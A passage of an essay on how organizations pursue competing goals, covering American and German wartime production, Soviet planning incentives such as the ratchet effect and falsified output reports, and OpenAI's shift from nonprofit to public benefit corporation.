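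A state that wanted only to win would still have to feed its workers and repair its railways, so civilian spending alone is not evidence of a second goal. But Britain kept fighting with civilian spending cut by a third, while the United States cut its own by less than 5%. American leaders could probably have cut more if they had cared only about winning sooner, although a shortage of ships limited how many troops and tanks they could send overseas.

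### Orders for more than the country could make

In the summer of 1940 about 5.3 million Americans were out of work, according to Tassava, so the Army and the Navy could at first both expand without taking much from each other. This organizational slack ran out during 1942. *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history, describes the services' most urgent programmes as in "violent collision" by that autumn.

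President Franklin Roosevelt had set up the War Production Board in January 1942 to coordinate the effort, under Donald Nelson, an executive from the retailer Sears. The economist Robert Nathan chaired its planning committee. Simon Kuznets, who had helped develop national income accounting in the 1930s, ran the committee's research.

Nathan and Kuznets worked out how much the whole economy could produce and how much of that could go to the war, whereas the services started from the weapons they wanted. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) record that at the committee's first meeting, in February 1942, Nathan estimated that year's national income at $105 to 110 billion, of which about $40 billion could go to munitions and war construction. The schedules already came to $47 billion, but Nelson decided to aim for that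 figure anyway.

By October the programme for 1943 had reached $97 billion, including work left over from 1942, and the committee put the country's capacity at about $75 billion. *Full Tide of War* gives a figure of $115 billion for the programme, so the size of the excess is uncertain. The Board's chief statistician also reported that copper supplies were 26% short of requirements and aluminium supplies 14% short.

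An equal cut of 23% for everyone would have brought the programme within capacity. But Roosevelt had insisted on his targets for aircraft and merchant ships. Together with aid to allies, these would take about $49 billion, which left much less for the rest:

other programmes wanted: 97 − 49 = $48 billion

capacity left for them: 75 − 49 = $26 billion

The other programmes, including equipment for the ground army and new factories, would have to shrink by almost half. The committee therefore recommended a smaller army.

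Ordering too much can leave a country with fewer weapons. Suppose 15 factories each have an order for one weapon that needs 10 tons of steel, and the country has 100 tons. If every factory gets an equal share, none can finish. If planners cancel five of the orders at the start, the country gets ten weapons. In 1942 officials found that some shipyards held steel they could not use for another 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels to fight submarines.

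General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supplies, rejected the committee's analysis. According to HistoryNet, he received its September report with "a snarl of fury". But on October 13 the Board resolved to tell the heads of the armed services that their programme was impossible. Kuznets had suggested moving some deliveries into 1944 instead of lowering the totals, because this would have the same effect and meet less opposition. Nelson did this, which let each service keep its orders on paper. The Army's supply programme for 1942 fell from $62 billion in February to $31 billion by November 12, about what the country produced.

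The committee's figures helped bring the total down, so some of the excess was a mistake. But ignorance was not the only problem, because officers who now knew the limit still defended their own programmes at the Board's meetings and demanded cuts in civilian goods. *Full Tide of War* concludes that few supply officers "cared about any other part of the program than their own". They all wanted to win the war, but each had a narrower goal that he could be blamed for missing.

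### How the Controlled Materials Plan divided steel

The government had first tried to settle these conflicts by ranking orders. A factory had to complete an order rated A-1 before one rated A-2, and so on. An official who gave an order a low rating risked blame if it arrived late, so officials gave A-1 to almost everything. The government split A-1 into ten grades and later added higher ones. Even an honest ranking would have been flawed, because it determines which order a steel mill fills first but not how many tanks are enough.

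The Controlled Materials Plan replaced this ranking with fixed quantities. Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the Board, announced it in November 1942. It covered only steel, copper and aluminium, in the expectation that production of everything else would adjust to them. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, and *Industrial Mobilization* describe how it worked. For a tank, the steps were these:

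1. The manufacturer listed the metal in each tank, including the parts its suppliers made, and sent the list to the War Department.
2. The War Department added up its needs and sent the total to the Board. Six other claimants did the same, among them the Navy, the Maritime Commission and an office for civilian supplies.
3. The Board compared all the requests with what the mills could produce and gave each claimant an allotment for the quarter.
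4. The War Department adjusted its plans to fit its allotment and divided the metal among its contractors. Each share came with a number that worked like a ration ticket.
5. The tank manufacturer kept what it needed and passed the rest of its allotment to its suppliers, who used the number to order metal from the mills. Cheating carried a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

In the last quarter of 1943 the claimants asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, 27.5% more than the expected supply. They knew the Board would cut their requests, so they had a reason to exaggerate. The Board allotted 16.9 million tons, still 10% more than the expected supply, possibly to keep the mills running at full capacity.

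The plan made the services' programmes fit together in total, but it did not give the services a common set of values. Each service made its own trade-offs within its allotment, so the Board never had to decide how many rifles a landing craft was worth, and nothing in the plan ensured that the Army's trade-offs matched the Navy's. Cyert and March described firms that avoid conflict in the same way, by letting each department decide its own part of the problem.

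Many historians have credited the plan with rescuing American war production, but Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that it came too late. When it became compulsory in July 1943, munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak. Production had accelerated after January 1942, following the attack on Pearl Harbor. Ammunition was the only main type of munitions whose production accelerated again in the next two years, and it did so before the plan took effect. Metal was also not very scarce by then. In the third quarter of 1943, the claimants passed on to their main contractors only 93% of the carbon steel they had received.

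Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that new factories took time to build and that the market coordinated much of the mobilization. They compare it to the California gold rush of 1849, when nobody had to order miners to go. Their figures for total output do not show whether the plan got steel to the weapons that mattered most. But if they are right about the market, much of the apparent unity came from the government paying profit-seeking firms to make what it wanted.

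### What Americans still wanted besides victory

The Army and Navy went on fighting the Board for control. *Production in U.S. Hampered by Divided Control*, a newspaper report from February 1943, quotes Nelson as saying that he was "fighting for my life" against their demands to abolish the Board. That same month, before the Controlled Materials Plan had started, he dismissed Eberstadt, whom the military favoured. By one account, Roosevelt came within hours of replacing Nelson.

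Roosevelt sometimes responded to a shortage by putting one man in charge of one product, such as rubber or oil. These "czars" came closer than anyone else in Washington to being single-goal maximizers, which caused trouble. The rubber director, for example, demanded components for his factories that other war programmes also needed. In May 1943 Roosevelt put James Byrnes, a former Supreme Court justice, in charge of settling such disputes. He had already told Byrnes, "Your decision is my decision". Yet when Byrnes told the services to set up boards to review their purchases, the Navy complied only after the President insisted.

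Farmers and workers also kept pursuing their own aims. A price-control law of January 1942 prevented the government from capping farm prices below 110% of "parity", a level based on what farmers could buy with their earnings before the First World War. Congress loosened this protection in October, when it gave Roosevelt the wider powers over prices and wages he had requested in September. In 1943 about half a million coal miners went on strike for higher pay, even though union leaders had promised not to strike during the war, and the government temporarily took over the mines.

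It is harder to tell whether civilian goods served victory or a separate goal. Some Army officers accused Nelson of "pampering" civilians by letting manufacturers make tractors and spare parts for cars and washing machines. Nelson replied that the Army would undermine its own supplies if it ruined the economy that produced them. Someone who cared only about victory could have made the same argument. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) finds that the limit Kuznets and Nathan identified on how far living standards could fall shaped the whole American war economy.

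These interests became visible once victory looked likely. War production peaked in November 1943, and Nelson wanted to let some factories return to civilian goods. Members of Congress, who faced elections in 1944, wanted this for factories in their districts. The Army opposed it because workers might leave for safer jobs. Some companies with large war contracts sided with the Army because they did not want competitors to reach the civilian market first. Roosevelt removed Nelson in the summer of 1944 and sent him on a mission to China.

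### Competing to please Hitler

Adolf Hitler's government was divided over control of the economy, even though Hitler, unlike Roosevelt, had no opposition parties, free press or independent unions to satisfy. Hermann Göring's Four Year Plan office, the Economics Ministry, the Armaments Ministry, the armed forces and the SS all claimed control over parts of it. Hitler often created a new office without closing the old one.

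Historian Ian Kershaw's "Working Towards the Führer" (1993) explains how such a government could still move in one direction. The phrase comes from a Nazi official who said in 1934 that everyone had a duty to work towards the leader along the lines he would wish. Hitler set broad aims and often left the details to others. Ambitious officials tried to guess what he wanted and do it before their rivals did. Their competition made the administration more chaotic but its policies more extreme. At the Tennessee Valley Authority, by contrast, local allies pulled the farm programme away from its original purpose.

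Harrison rejects historians' earlier view that this infighting kept Germany from mobilizing fully until it was too late, since the military already took 40% of national income in 1940 and 52% in 1941. Adam Tooze reaches a similar conclusion in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006). He attributes much of the later rise in weapons production to earlier investment and larger supplies of steel and labour, including forced labour, although the armaments minister Albert Speer took credit for it.

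Most of Germany's waste was inside military industry. German firms relied on skilled craftsmen and kept improving their designs, which kept costs high and output low. They began to switch to mass production only in 1942 and 1943. This looks more like a state pursuing victory inefficiently than one pursuing another goal.

But Nazi Germany also pursued mass killing as a goal, even when this hurt the war effort. By early 1942 about two million Soviet prisoners of war had died in German hands, most of them from hunger, disease and shooting, while German industry was short of workers. In February 1943, weeks after the defeat at Stalingrad, police arrested Jewish workers in Berlin's armaments factories and deported thousands of them to Auschwitz. Nazi leaders believed that Jews were an enemy in the war, so they saw less conflict between genocide and victory than an outsider would. Tooze also links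 the prisoners' starvation to Germany's shortage of food. But a government that valued people only for their use in winning the war would have kept many of these victims alive to work.

Dictatorships also did not consistently mobilize more than democracies. Italy's military burden never rose above 23%. Britain raised its burden by 38 percentage points between 1939 and 1941, compared with 29 for Germany, though Germany had started from a higher level. The Soviet Union raised its burden by 44 points in two years while its administration was, in Harrison's word, a "shambles". Effective central control returned only after the war had turned in the Soviet Union's favour, so even the most mobilized of the Allies did not mobilize through an orderly plan.

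### Why the unity was possible, and why it ended

Fear of defeat made people willing to give up other things, but it did not guarantee that a state could mobilize. Italy and Japan still had low military burdens in 1942, and Italy's did not rise even as the fighting reached its territory. Harrison argues that this was because both countries depended on imports, which the Allies cut off. Britain also depended on imports, but it could still bring in food and fuel by sea and had the transport and administration to distribute them.

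Wartime goals were also unusually easy to measure. A government can count ships and tons of steel, but would struggle to measure justice or good health. Even so, a count could be a poor measure of what the military needed. One member of Nathan's committee and the Board's chief statistician preferred to set aircraft targets by weight rather than by number of planes, because counting planes would treat a small fighter as equal to a heavy bomber.

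People could also expect the war to end, and rationing or a limit on wages is easier to accept for a few years than for life. But anyone who expects an emergency to end has a reason to prepare for what comes afterwards, as the American companies worried about their competitors did in 1944.

The shared goal disappeared almost as soon as the danger did. In July 1945, with Japan still fighting, British voters replaced Winston Churchill's government with a Labour one that promised a national health service. The War Production Board closed that November. Most of the people who had made weapons or fought with them were soon doing something else. According to the Independent Institute, the share of the American labour force that was either unemployed or in war-related work was above 40% in the fiscal years 1943 to 1945, almost all of it war-related, and then fell abruptly to about 10%.

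### Russia since 2022

Russia's war against Ukraine has taken a much smaller share of its economy than the Soviet peak of 61%. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put Russian military spending at about 7% of national output in 2024. But military spending takes a large and growing share of the government's budget. *Russia raises its war budget by 27% and expands the army again* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that the government plans to spend a record 17.1 trillion rubles on defence in 2027. The 27% increase seems to be over an earlier plan, not over spending in 2026.

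Other purposes are losing out in Russia. The 2027 budget gives the army, police and security services twice as much as it gives to social policy, health and education, according to *Who Is Funding Russia's War in the 2027 Budget?* (Prokopenko, 2026). *Butter melted down into guns* (Belkin, 2026) reports that the government is also cutting social spending again.

This spending conflicts with the central bank's goal of keeping inflation near 4%. Arms factories and the army compete with civilian employers for workers, which pushes up wages and then prices. The bank raised its main interest rate to 21% in October 2024 to slow these increases. High rates hurt civilian firms that need to borrow, and they make the government's debt more expensive. *Putin’s 2027 Budget Sends Russia’s Domestic Market Into a Panic*, from the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, puts the 2027 deficit at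 $65 billion. In *Russia's 2027 Budget*, Kolyandr (2026) doubts that the government can keep to its plan.

Roosevelt dealt with a similar conflict through price controls and rationing. Russia has relied much more on interest rates and has left most of its consumer economy to the market. The central bank's policy does not prove that the Kremlin has a second goal, because low inflation also helps a war effort by preserving the value of soldiers' and arms workers' pay. The Kremlin's recruitment policy is better evidence. The government called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, and hundreds of thousands of people left the country. It then turned to large bonuses to attract volunteers, which cost money that it could have spent on weapons but spared most families from a draft.

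## The Soviet planned economy: a dictator's priorities and his managers' aims

In the Soviet Union, Joseph Stalin did not have to bargain with a legislature, farmers, unions or private companies, as Roosevelt did even in wartime. From 1929 his government forced the peasants onto collective farms and replaced most markets with orders from above. By the mid-1930s the state owned the whole economy (Gregory 2003, *The Political Economy of Stalinism*). If a ruler can give an economy a single goal by abolishing private owners, competitors and elections, Stalin should have been able to do it.

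The Soviet government kept most of its economic records secret until it collapsed in 1991. *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison, 2005) surveys what historians have since found in the archives for the years up to Stalin's death in 1953. From about 1932 Stalin got his way on every question he took up, but he could take up only a small share of the important ones.

### How the plans were made

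In the 1930s the Politburo, a committee of about ten men at the top of the Communist Party, consistently set just three targets: the number of roubles to invest, the amount of grain to collect from farms, and the use of foreign currency. It also made thousands of smaller decisions a year, including some about the price of vegetables in Moscow. This differs from the textbook account, in which expert planners worked out how much steel, coal and cloth the country needed, and factories produced it.

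The state planning agency, Gosplan, drew up broad targets for each branch of industry, but it had less power than outsiders assumed. Stalin disliked calculations that limited what he could demand, and in 1929 he purged the planners who argued for realistic targets. After that, Gosplan avoided detailed decisions. Stalin kept it mainly because he needed someone to tell him the truth, and its staff could do so because he did not hold them responsible for production.

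Ministries divided the targets among their enterprises, usually in roubles of output because most factories made many different products. The enterprises then negotiated with one another over who would supply what.

Any superior could change a plan at any time, so everyone appealed to superiors. Early in 1933 the Politburo rejected a plan for distributing vehicles that its own committee had approved, and tripled the Kazakhstan party committee's share. In 1946 the minister of the aviation industry complained that "it is better to have one plan than to change it twenty times". Historians searching the ministries' archives have found only one annual plan marked as final, for light industry in 1939.

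Stalin wanted this freedom, because a final plan would have bound him too. But since he could overrule anyone, his subordinates found it safest to refer everything to him. In 1934 he spent about 1,700 hours in official meetings. In September 1933 he wrote to his colleagues, "The paperwork you are throwing at me is piling up to my chest", and told them to decide for themselves, but a few weeks later he scolded them for not distributing tractors exactly as he had proposed.

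### Ministers who changed jobs

After 1930 the Politburo's members agreed on the general direction of policy, but they fought for their own departments. Sergo Ordzhonikidze pursued disloyal managers while running the party's control commission, then defended them once he became minister of heavy industry. Lazar Kaganovich spoke for the economy as a whole while overseeing transport for the party, but he demanded more rails and investment as soon as he became transport minister.

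This is better evidence for the slogan "where you stand depends on where you sit" than anything in the Cuban missile crisis, because the same men argued for different policies after they changed jobs. Kaganovich may also have changed his view because he learned in his new post how bad the railways were. But Stalin, who had chosen these men for their loyalty, thought they were being selfish. He accused one deputy minister of turning the party "into a conglomerate of branch groups".

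Stalin's circle did not always put the economy first either. Vehicles were extremely scarce in the early 1930s, and the leadership kept a reserve to hand out on request. Economists who studied the requests from 1932 and 1933 found that political backing helped predict which ones succeeded, while economic arguments did not. Like Leopold, Stalin seems to have used some of his wealth to reward supporters.

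### How managers met their targets

A factory director's income and career depended on fulfilling the plan. Harrison (2010) reports in *Forging Success* that a director who fell one percentage point short in a month usually lost a bonus worth 20 to 50% of his basic salary. Yet he could not rely on his supplies arriving or his target staying the same.

Directors protected themselves by asking for more than they needed and hiding spare materials, machines and workers. One supply official was puzzled to find that factories had received 40% of the supplies they requested and still produced 102% of their plan. The previous year they had produced 103%, again with 40% of the supplies. The hidden stocks were a form of organizational slack, but they were illegal, and other factories might badly need them.

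Enterprises also used unofficial supply agents known as tolkachi, or "pushers". FEE, a free-market advocacy group, says they traded goods secretly, using bribes, presents and favours. The government tried to stop enterprises from keeping agents in Moscow, but ministers also told managers to get results whatever it took, which was seldom possible without such deals.

A factory with a target in roubles could also meet it by raising prices without producing more. Harrison and Kim explain in *Plans, Prices, and Corruption* (2006) that planners monitored the prices of existing products but based the price of a new one on the factory's reported costs. Factories therefore kept introducing models that were new mostly in name. Officially, machinery output grew by 11.2% a year between 1951 and 1987, but the CIA estimated 5.6% after trying to remove hidden price increases. For fuels, which offer little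 scope for new models, the two figures were almost identical. Most of those years came after Stalin, but Harrison and Kim put hidden inflation across industry at 150 to 200% between 1928 and 1955.

Some managers lied about their output. In August 1943 a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported that it had fulfilled its monthly plan, but it did not complete that plan until September 15. On the last day of September it still had 44% of that month's plan to produce. The regional party secretary stepped in, but only to tell the director to catch up quietly. On October 2 the factory reported that it had fulfilled 100.3% of its September plan, and the minister congratulated it on winning third prize in a national competition. Harrison thinks the scheme probably came to light because the workers knew they had not earned the prize and grumbled about it.

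Harrison and Kim argue that many of these managers spent illegal income on the supplies they needed to fulfil the plan, so not all of them were working against it. However, they were trying to reach a reported number. That number had begun as a way to get the tanks Stalin wanted, so this is a clear case of goal displacement.

### The ratchet effect

Planners seldom knew what a factory could produce, so they usually set its target a little above last year's output. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analyses the resulting problem, which is that a manager who does well earns a reward now but faces a harder target later.

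Suppose a factory can make 120 tractors a year and has a target of 100. Its manager earns 1,000 roubles for meeting the target and 20 more for each tractor above it. Next year's target will be this year's output plus three. He can make all 120 tractors, or make only 100 and report that the factory can do no more.

| Year | Target if he makes all he can | Output | Bonus | Target if he holds back | Output | Bonus |
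|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 1,400 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 123 | 120 | 0 | 103 | 103 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 123 | 120 | 0 | 106 | 106 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 123 | 120 | 0 | 109 | 109 | 1,000 |

The manager earns 4,000 roubles over four years by holding back and only 1,400 by doing his best. The state loses 62 tractors.

Both sides could do better if the planners promised to leave the target at 100 for four years. The manager would make 120 tractors every year and earn 5,600 roubles, and the state would get the 62 tractors for another 1,600 roubles in bonuses. But once he has made 120, the planners know he can and will be tempted to raise the target. The model in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) is built on the planners' inability to make a binding promise. A manager had little reason to trust such a promise from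 Stalin's government, which treated every plan as provisional.

Economists have disagreed about how well this describes real planning. David Granick argued in 1980 that Soviet statistics showed no ratchet. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* replies that his own Soviet sources prove there was one, and that East German planners also adjusted targets partly in response to performance. In *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, Bain, Miller and colleagues question whether a ratchet always leads managers to hide what they can do. In the example, a manager who expected to move to another factory after a year would do better to make all 120 tractors.

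### Why punishment did not remove the incentive

Harsher penalties for missing a target would make the manager in this example even more careful to hold back, because making 120 tractors would cause him to miss the next target. Planners could punish him for hiding capacity only if they found out, and the people who could tell them were mostly his own staff and local officials, who shared the bonuses or the credit.

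When an order failed, Stalin also often could not tell whether the manager had slacked or the order had been impossible. Markevich's *The Dictator's Dilemma* examines how the party's control commission dealt with about 500 such cases. In just over half of them, the commission helped the people responsible while also punishing or threatening them. In another 28%, it punished them without helping. In 1940 the Politburo gave the aircraft industry extra resources after it missed its targets, but in 1946 Stalin imprisoned the industry's minister over defective aircraft.

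The government rarely kept up a campaign against false reports. A secret decree in 1946 led to 160 trials, but the number fell to almost nothing within a year. Harrison found that senior officials who had known about a fraud seldom stood trial with the managers.

Coercion of ordinary workers was much more extensive. A law of June 1940 made 20 minutes' unauthorized absence a crime. Soviet courts passed 35.8 million sentences between 1940 and mid-1955, mostly for offences at work and theft of state property. Even so, the courts missed most offenders. In eight branches of industry in 1947, almost a third of a million people left their jobs illegally, and fewer than 55,000 were convicted. Managers covered for workers they wanted to keep, while a bus breakdown could make dozens of normally punctual people guilty of a crime. Because the threat could fall on hard workers and miss lazy ones, it gave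 neither group much reason to change.

The labour camps are the extreme case. They held about 2.5 million people when Stalin died. In 1950 they had one guard for every ten prisoners, yet the camps' own officials concluded that the prisoners produced too little to yield a surplus. In the late 1940s these officials proposed releasing all but the most dangerous prisoners, but Stalin refused. Within three months of Stalin's death, the security chief Lavrenty Beria had released 1.5 million.

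Scholars still differ over what coercion achieved. Harrison (2002), in *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy*, uses a model to show that heavy coercion can keep output high and stable. Gregory and Harrison (2004), in *Accumulation and Labor Coercion Under Late Stalinism*, think the economy did better once Stalin's successors relaxed coercion. Coercion worked best on what officials could see. For example, they could make a collective farm sow more land but could not tell whether it farmed the land well.

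### What did the rulers maximize?

So far we have assumed that Stalin had a single goal that his subordinates could frustrate. His speeches are poor evidence of what it was, so Temin, in *Soviet and Nazi economic planning*, infers the planners' aims from what they did as well as what they said.

Most scholars have thought that Soviet rulers wanted total output to grow, whatever it consisted of. Kontorovich and Wein (2009), in *What did the Soviet Rulers Maximise?*, argue that this would have been irrational and that the rulers' main objective was military might. Using steel to build steelworks that make more steel is useless until some of that steel goes into something that somebody wants, such as a tank.

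Gregory and Harrison propose that Stalin tried to maximize the surplus, meaning what the country produced minus what its people consumed. Unless war seemed close, he used the surplus mainly for investment, which quadrupled between 1928 and 1937 while total output doubled. He could not push consumption down indefinitely, because underfed workers slow down, stay away or strike. Suppose the choices look like this, in billions of roubles:

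| Workers' consumption | Output | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 50 | 115 | 65 |
| 60 | 135 | 75 |
| 70 | 142 | 72 |

A ruler who cared nothing for the workers would still give them 60. He would lose 10 by giving them 10 too little but only 3 by giving them 10 too much, so he would worry more about underfeeding them. Stalin behaved much like this. The Politburo constantly discussed supplies for shops, and he personally ordered consumer goods for cities where productivity was falling. In 1933 and 1937 the Politburo also cut investment because it feared inflation and rising building costs. Gregory and Harrison interpret these cuts as a way to avoid provoking the workers.

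This account is hard to separate from Kontorovich and Wein's, because investment in heavy industry in 1930 meant more weapons in 1940. The priority Stalin gave to heavy industry and military orders does count against the idea that he sought growth for its own sake. Kontorovich and Wein also argue for their view on the grounds that it makes the rulers rational, but this argument is weaker because the rulers may not have been rational.

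The Great Terror of 1937–38 is hard to explain as an attempt to increase investment or military strength. While Germany was rearming, Stalin had many of his most senior officers and a generation of experienced managers shot. He seems to have wanted to destroy anyone who might side with an enemy in a war. He may have thought this would make the country stronger, but he was willing to give up a great deal of military and industrial skill to secure his regime. Yet he did not always put security first. Collectivization set off thousands of peasant protests and revolts in 1930, and a ruler who wanted only to stay in power could have industrialized more slowly.

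Stalin therefore probably had several aims and weighted them differently as the threats he saw changed. This explanation fits the record well, but partly because it could fit almost any record. To test it, researchers would have to specify beforehand which aims he would give up in response to which threats.

### Hungry workers and hungry peasants

In 1932 and 1933 Stalin had to choose whom to feed. In April 1932 thousands of textile workers in the Ivanovo region went on strike over ration cuts. The government arrested some of the leaders but also sent food. In May, partly because of the strikes, it reduced the planned grain collection and allowed farmers to sell their surplus at market prices.

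The peasants had less power to disrupt industry. Harvests fell after collectivization, and the state took a larger share of them. The government threatened to execute people who stole even small amounts of grain from their own collective farms. Between 5.5 and 6.5 million people died in the famine. The historians R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft found that officials gave food to people who could still work in the fields and denied it to those already in hospital from hunger. A government trying to save as many lives as possible would not have done this, but one concerned with the next harvest might have.

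The famine was also a disaster for production, since peasants slaughtered their livestock and the farms lost workers. Davies and Wheatcroft conclude that the leaders blundered and then tried to limit the damage. Other historians argue that Stalin deliberately used hunger to break resistance in Ukraine, where the government stopped starving peasants from leaving in January 1933. If they are right, political control mattered more to him than the harvest. On either account, he treated peasants' lives mainly as a means to other goals.

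The cut in investment in 1933 is consistent with several ultimate goals. To prevent unrest, a ruler might accept less investment in one year whether he wanted as much investment as possible over ten years, wanted weapons, or feared for his position.

### The atomic bomb

Stalin came closest to giving people a single goal when a programme was small enough for him to watch. In August 1945, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, he put Beria in charge of building a Soviet atomic bomb and gave him first claim on scientists, materials and prison labour. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

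The atomic bomb project avoided much of what went wrong in ordinary factories. Gregory and Harrison note that in the atomic and aerospace industries, the decisive information about where to put resources came from watching progress abroad. The Americans had already shown that a bomb would work, and Soviet spies had supplied the American design. A manager also could not pass off a failed test as a success the way a tank factory could report unfinished tanks as finished.

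The bomb even took precedence over ideology. In 1948 Stalin backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's attack on genetics, which ruined Soviet biology for years. Officials planned a conference for 1949 to condemn modern physics in the same way, but it never took place. David Holloway recounts in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the project's scientific director told Beria there could be no bomb without relativity and quantum mechanics.

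This concentration of effort harmed other people. The plutonium plant in the Urals dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, which villagers downstream used for drinking water. Famine returned in 1946–47, while the bomb project was taking whatever it needed. The economist Michael Ellman found that the country had enough food to keep everyone alive, but the state held the grain and denied it to many of those who died. The bomb project did not cause the famine, but the government treated the survival of its peasants very differently from its first priority.

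Military work in general got more help than the rest of the economy, but the difference was smaller than one might expect. In Markevich's data, the control commission provided extra materials in 38% of defence cases and 26% of others. The gap was statistically significant in his tests, and it may understate the effect of priority because some civilian orders were also high priorities for Stalin.

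Stalin could not have run the whole economy like the bomb project, because priority for one programme meant others had to wait. Priority also attracted people with other aims. Aircraft designers kept getting money for steam-powered bombers long after the idea had failed to produce results. In 1935 military shipbuilders ignored orders from the highest state authority, saying the orders interfered with military work.

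## OpenAI: a founding mission under pressure for capital

Stalin could give his atomic bomb project whatever it needed, but OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has had to persuade investors to fund its attempt to build a technology that could also transform the world. Its founders foresaw that money might change their aims and wrote rules to prevent this. OpenAI has published its rules at each stage, and several of its leaders testified in court in 2026, so we can trace what each group wanted whenever the rules changed.

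### From charity to capped profit

In December 2015, OpenAI introduced itself as a nonprofit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, an investor, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla. Donors pledged $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), the founders had decided by 2017 that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk, who gave $38 million in all, wanted control. The others refused, and he left the board in 2018.

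That year OpenAI declared in its charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits everyone. If a careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping it. But the charter also gave OpenAI a reason to raise money. OpenAI thought it could not guide AI's effects on society unless its own systems were among the most advanced, and by that reasoning almost anything that paid for bigger computers served the mission.

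In March 2019, OpenAI announced that it would need billions of dollars and that it had set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Investors and employees had to accept in writing that the charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those directors could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

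Unlike the private equity owners of nursing homes, the investors therefore could not give orders, but they could refuse to put in more money. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023.

### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman as chief executive because, as OpenAI (2023) put it, he "was not consistently candid" with the directors. The four remaining directors were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors who owned no shares. RTÉ reports that Sutskever later testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying". According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Tasha McCauley, one of the independent directors, testified that the board doubted it could still oversee the for-profit company just as the stakes for safety were about to rise.

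Within three days of Altman's dismissal, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever also signed the letter. Some investors were considering legal action. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, so it stood to benefit wherever he worked. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and two of the independent directors left the board.

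The directors had the legal right to choose a chief executive, but they could not make anyone work for him. Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave believable, because the company could give them both salaries and computers.

The employees' motives are harder to establish. In their letter, they accused the directors of having "undermined our mission and company", but many also had money at stake. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that one employee confirmed at the trial that his equity was worth more than $10 million. The threat to move to Microsoft is consistent with either motive. A mass move would probably have destroyed much of the value of OpenAI's shares, so the employees might have cared more about Altman or their work than about wealth. But they would not have to leave if the threat succeeded, and bringing Altman back also protected their shares.

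The conflict involved more than safety and profit. Emmett Shear, briefly interim chief executive, said that the board had not acted over a specific disagreement about safety and did not oppose commercial products. Yet according to the staff letter described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* (2023), the board had said that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. The staff who signed the letter were trying to remove the directors, so their account may not be fair. If it is, the directors put the mission above the organization's survival, which is the reverse of the goal displacement that sociologists expect, but they lacked the power to act on that priority.

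### The safety teams

In 2024 OpenAI closed two teams that worked on the long-term risks of AI. One, Superalignment, studied how to keep very capable systems under human control. Jan Leike, who had led it with Sutskever, resigned in May and complained publicly that safety had come second to products. Rosie Campbell worked on the other team, AGI Readiness. She testified that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products. The company let her team look for other jobs inside OpenAI, but she found none where she could continue the work she wanted to do.

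The safety researchers had much less leverage than the staff as a whole had in 2023. The board gave in when nearly all employees threatened to leave, but OpenAI could carry on without a few dozen specialists.

Departures like these can narrow an organization's aims even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers put safety first and 15 of them resign. The share who put safety first falls from 30% to about 18% before the next dispute begins.

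### What each side got in 2025

By 2025 investors wanted ordinary shares instead of capped returns, and they could make their funding conditional on getting them. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reports that $22.5 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing its restructuring.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a different kind of leverage, because they enforce charity law. An early version of the plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, critics urged the two officials to stop this, arguing that the founders had designed nonprofit control to keep market forces from overwhelming OpenAI's charitable purpose. The nonprofit kept control. Taylor (2025), the board's chair, writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI made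 several changes after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general.

The deal closed in October 2025, and the company became a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company, Microsoft holds about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion. Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032 but lost its exclusive right to supply cloud computing, according to Fortune (2025).

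How much the nonprofit lost when OpenAI removed the caps depends on how successful the company becomes. For example, if the caps had given investors and employees the first $1 trillion of the company's value and left the rest to the nonprofit, the nonprofit would have received a share only if OpenAI became worth more than $1 trillion.

| Total value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share with caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
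|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | 0 | $0.26 trillion |
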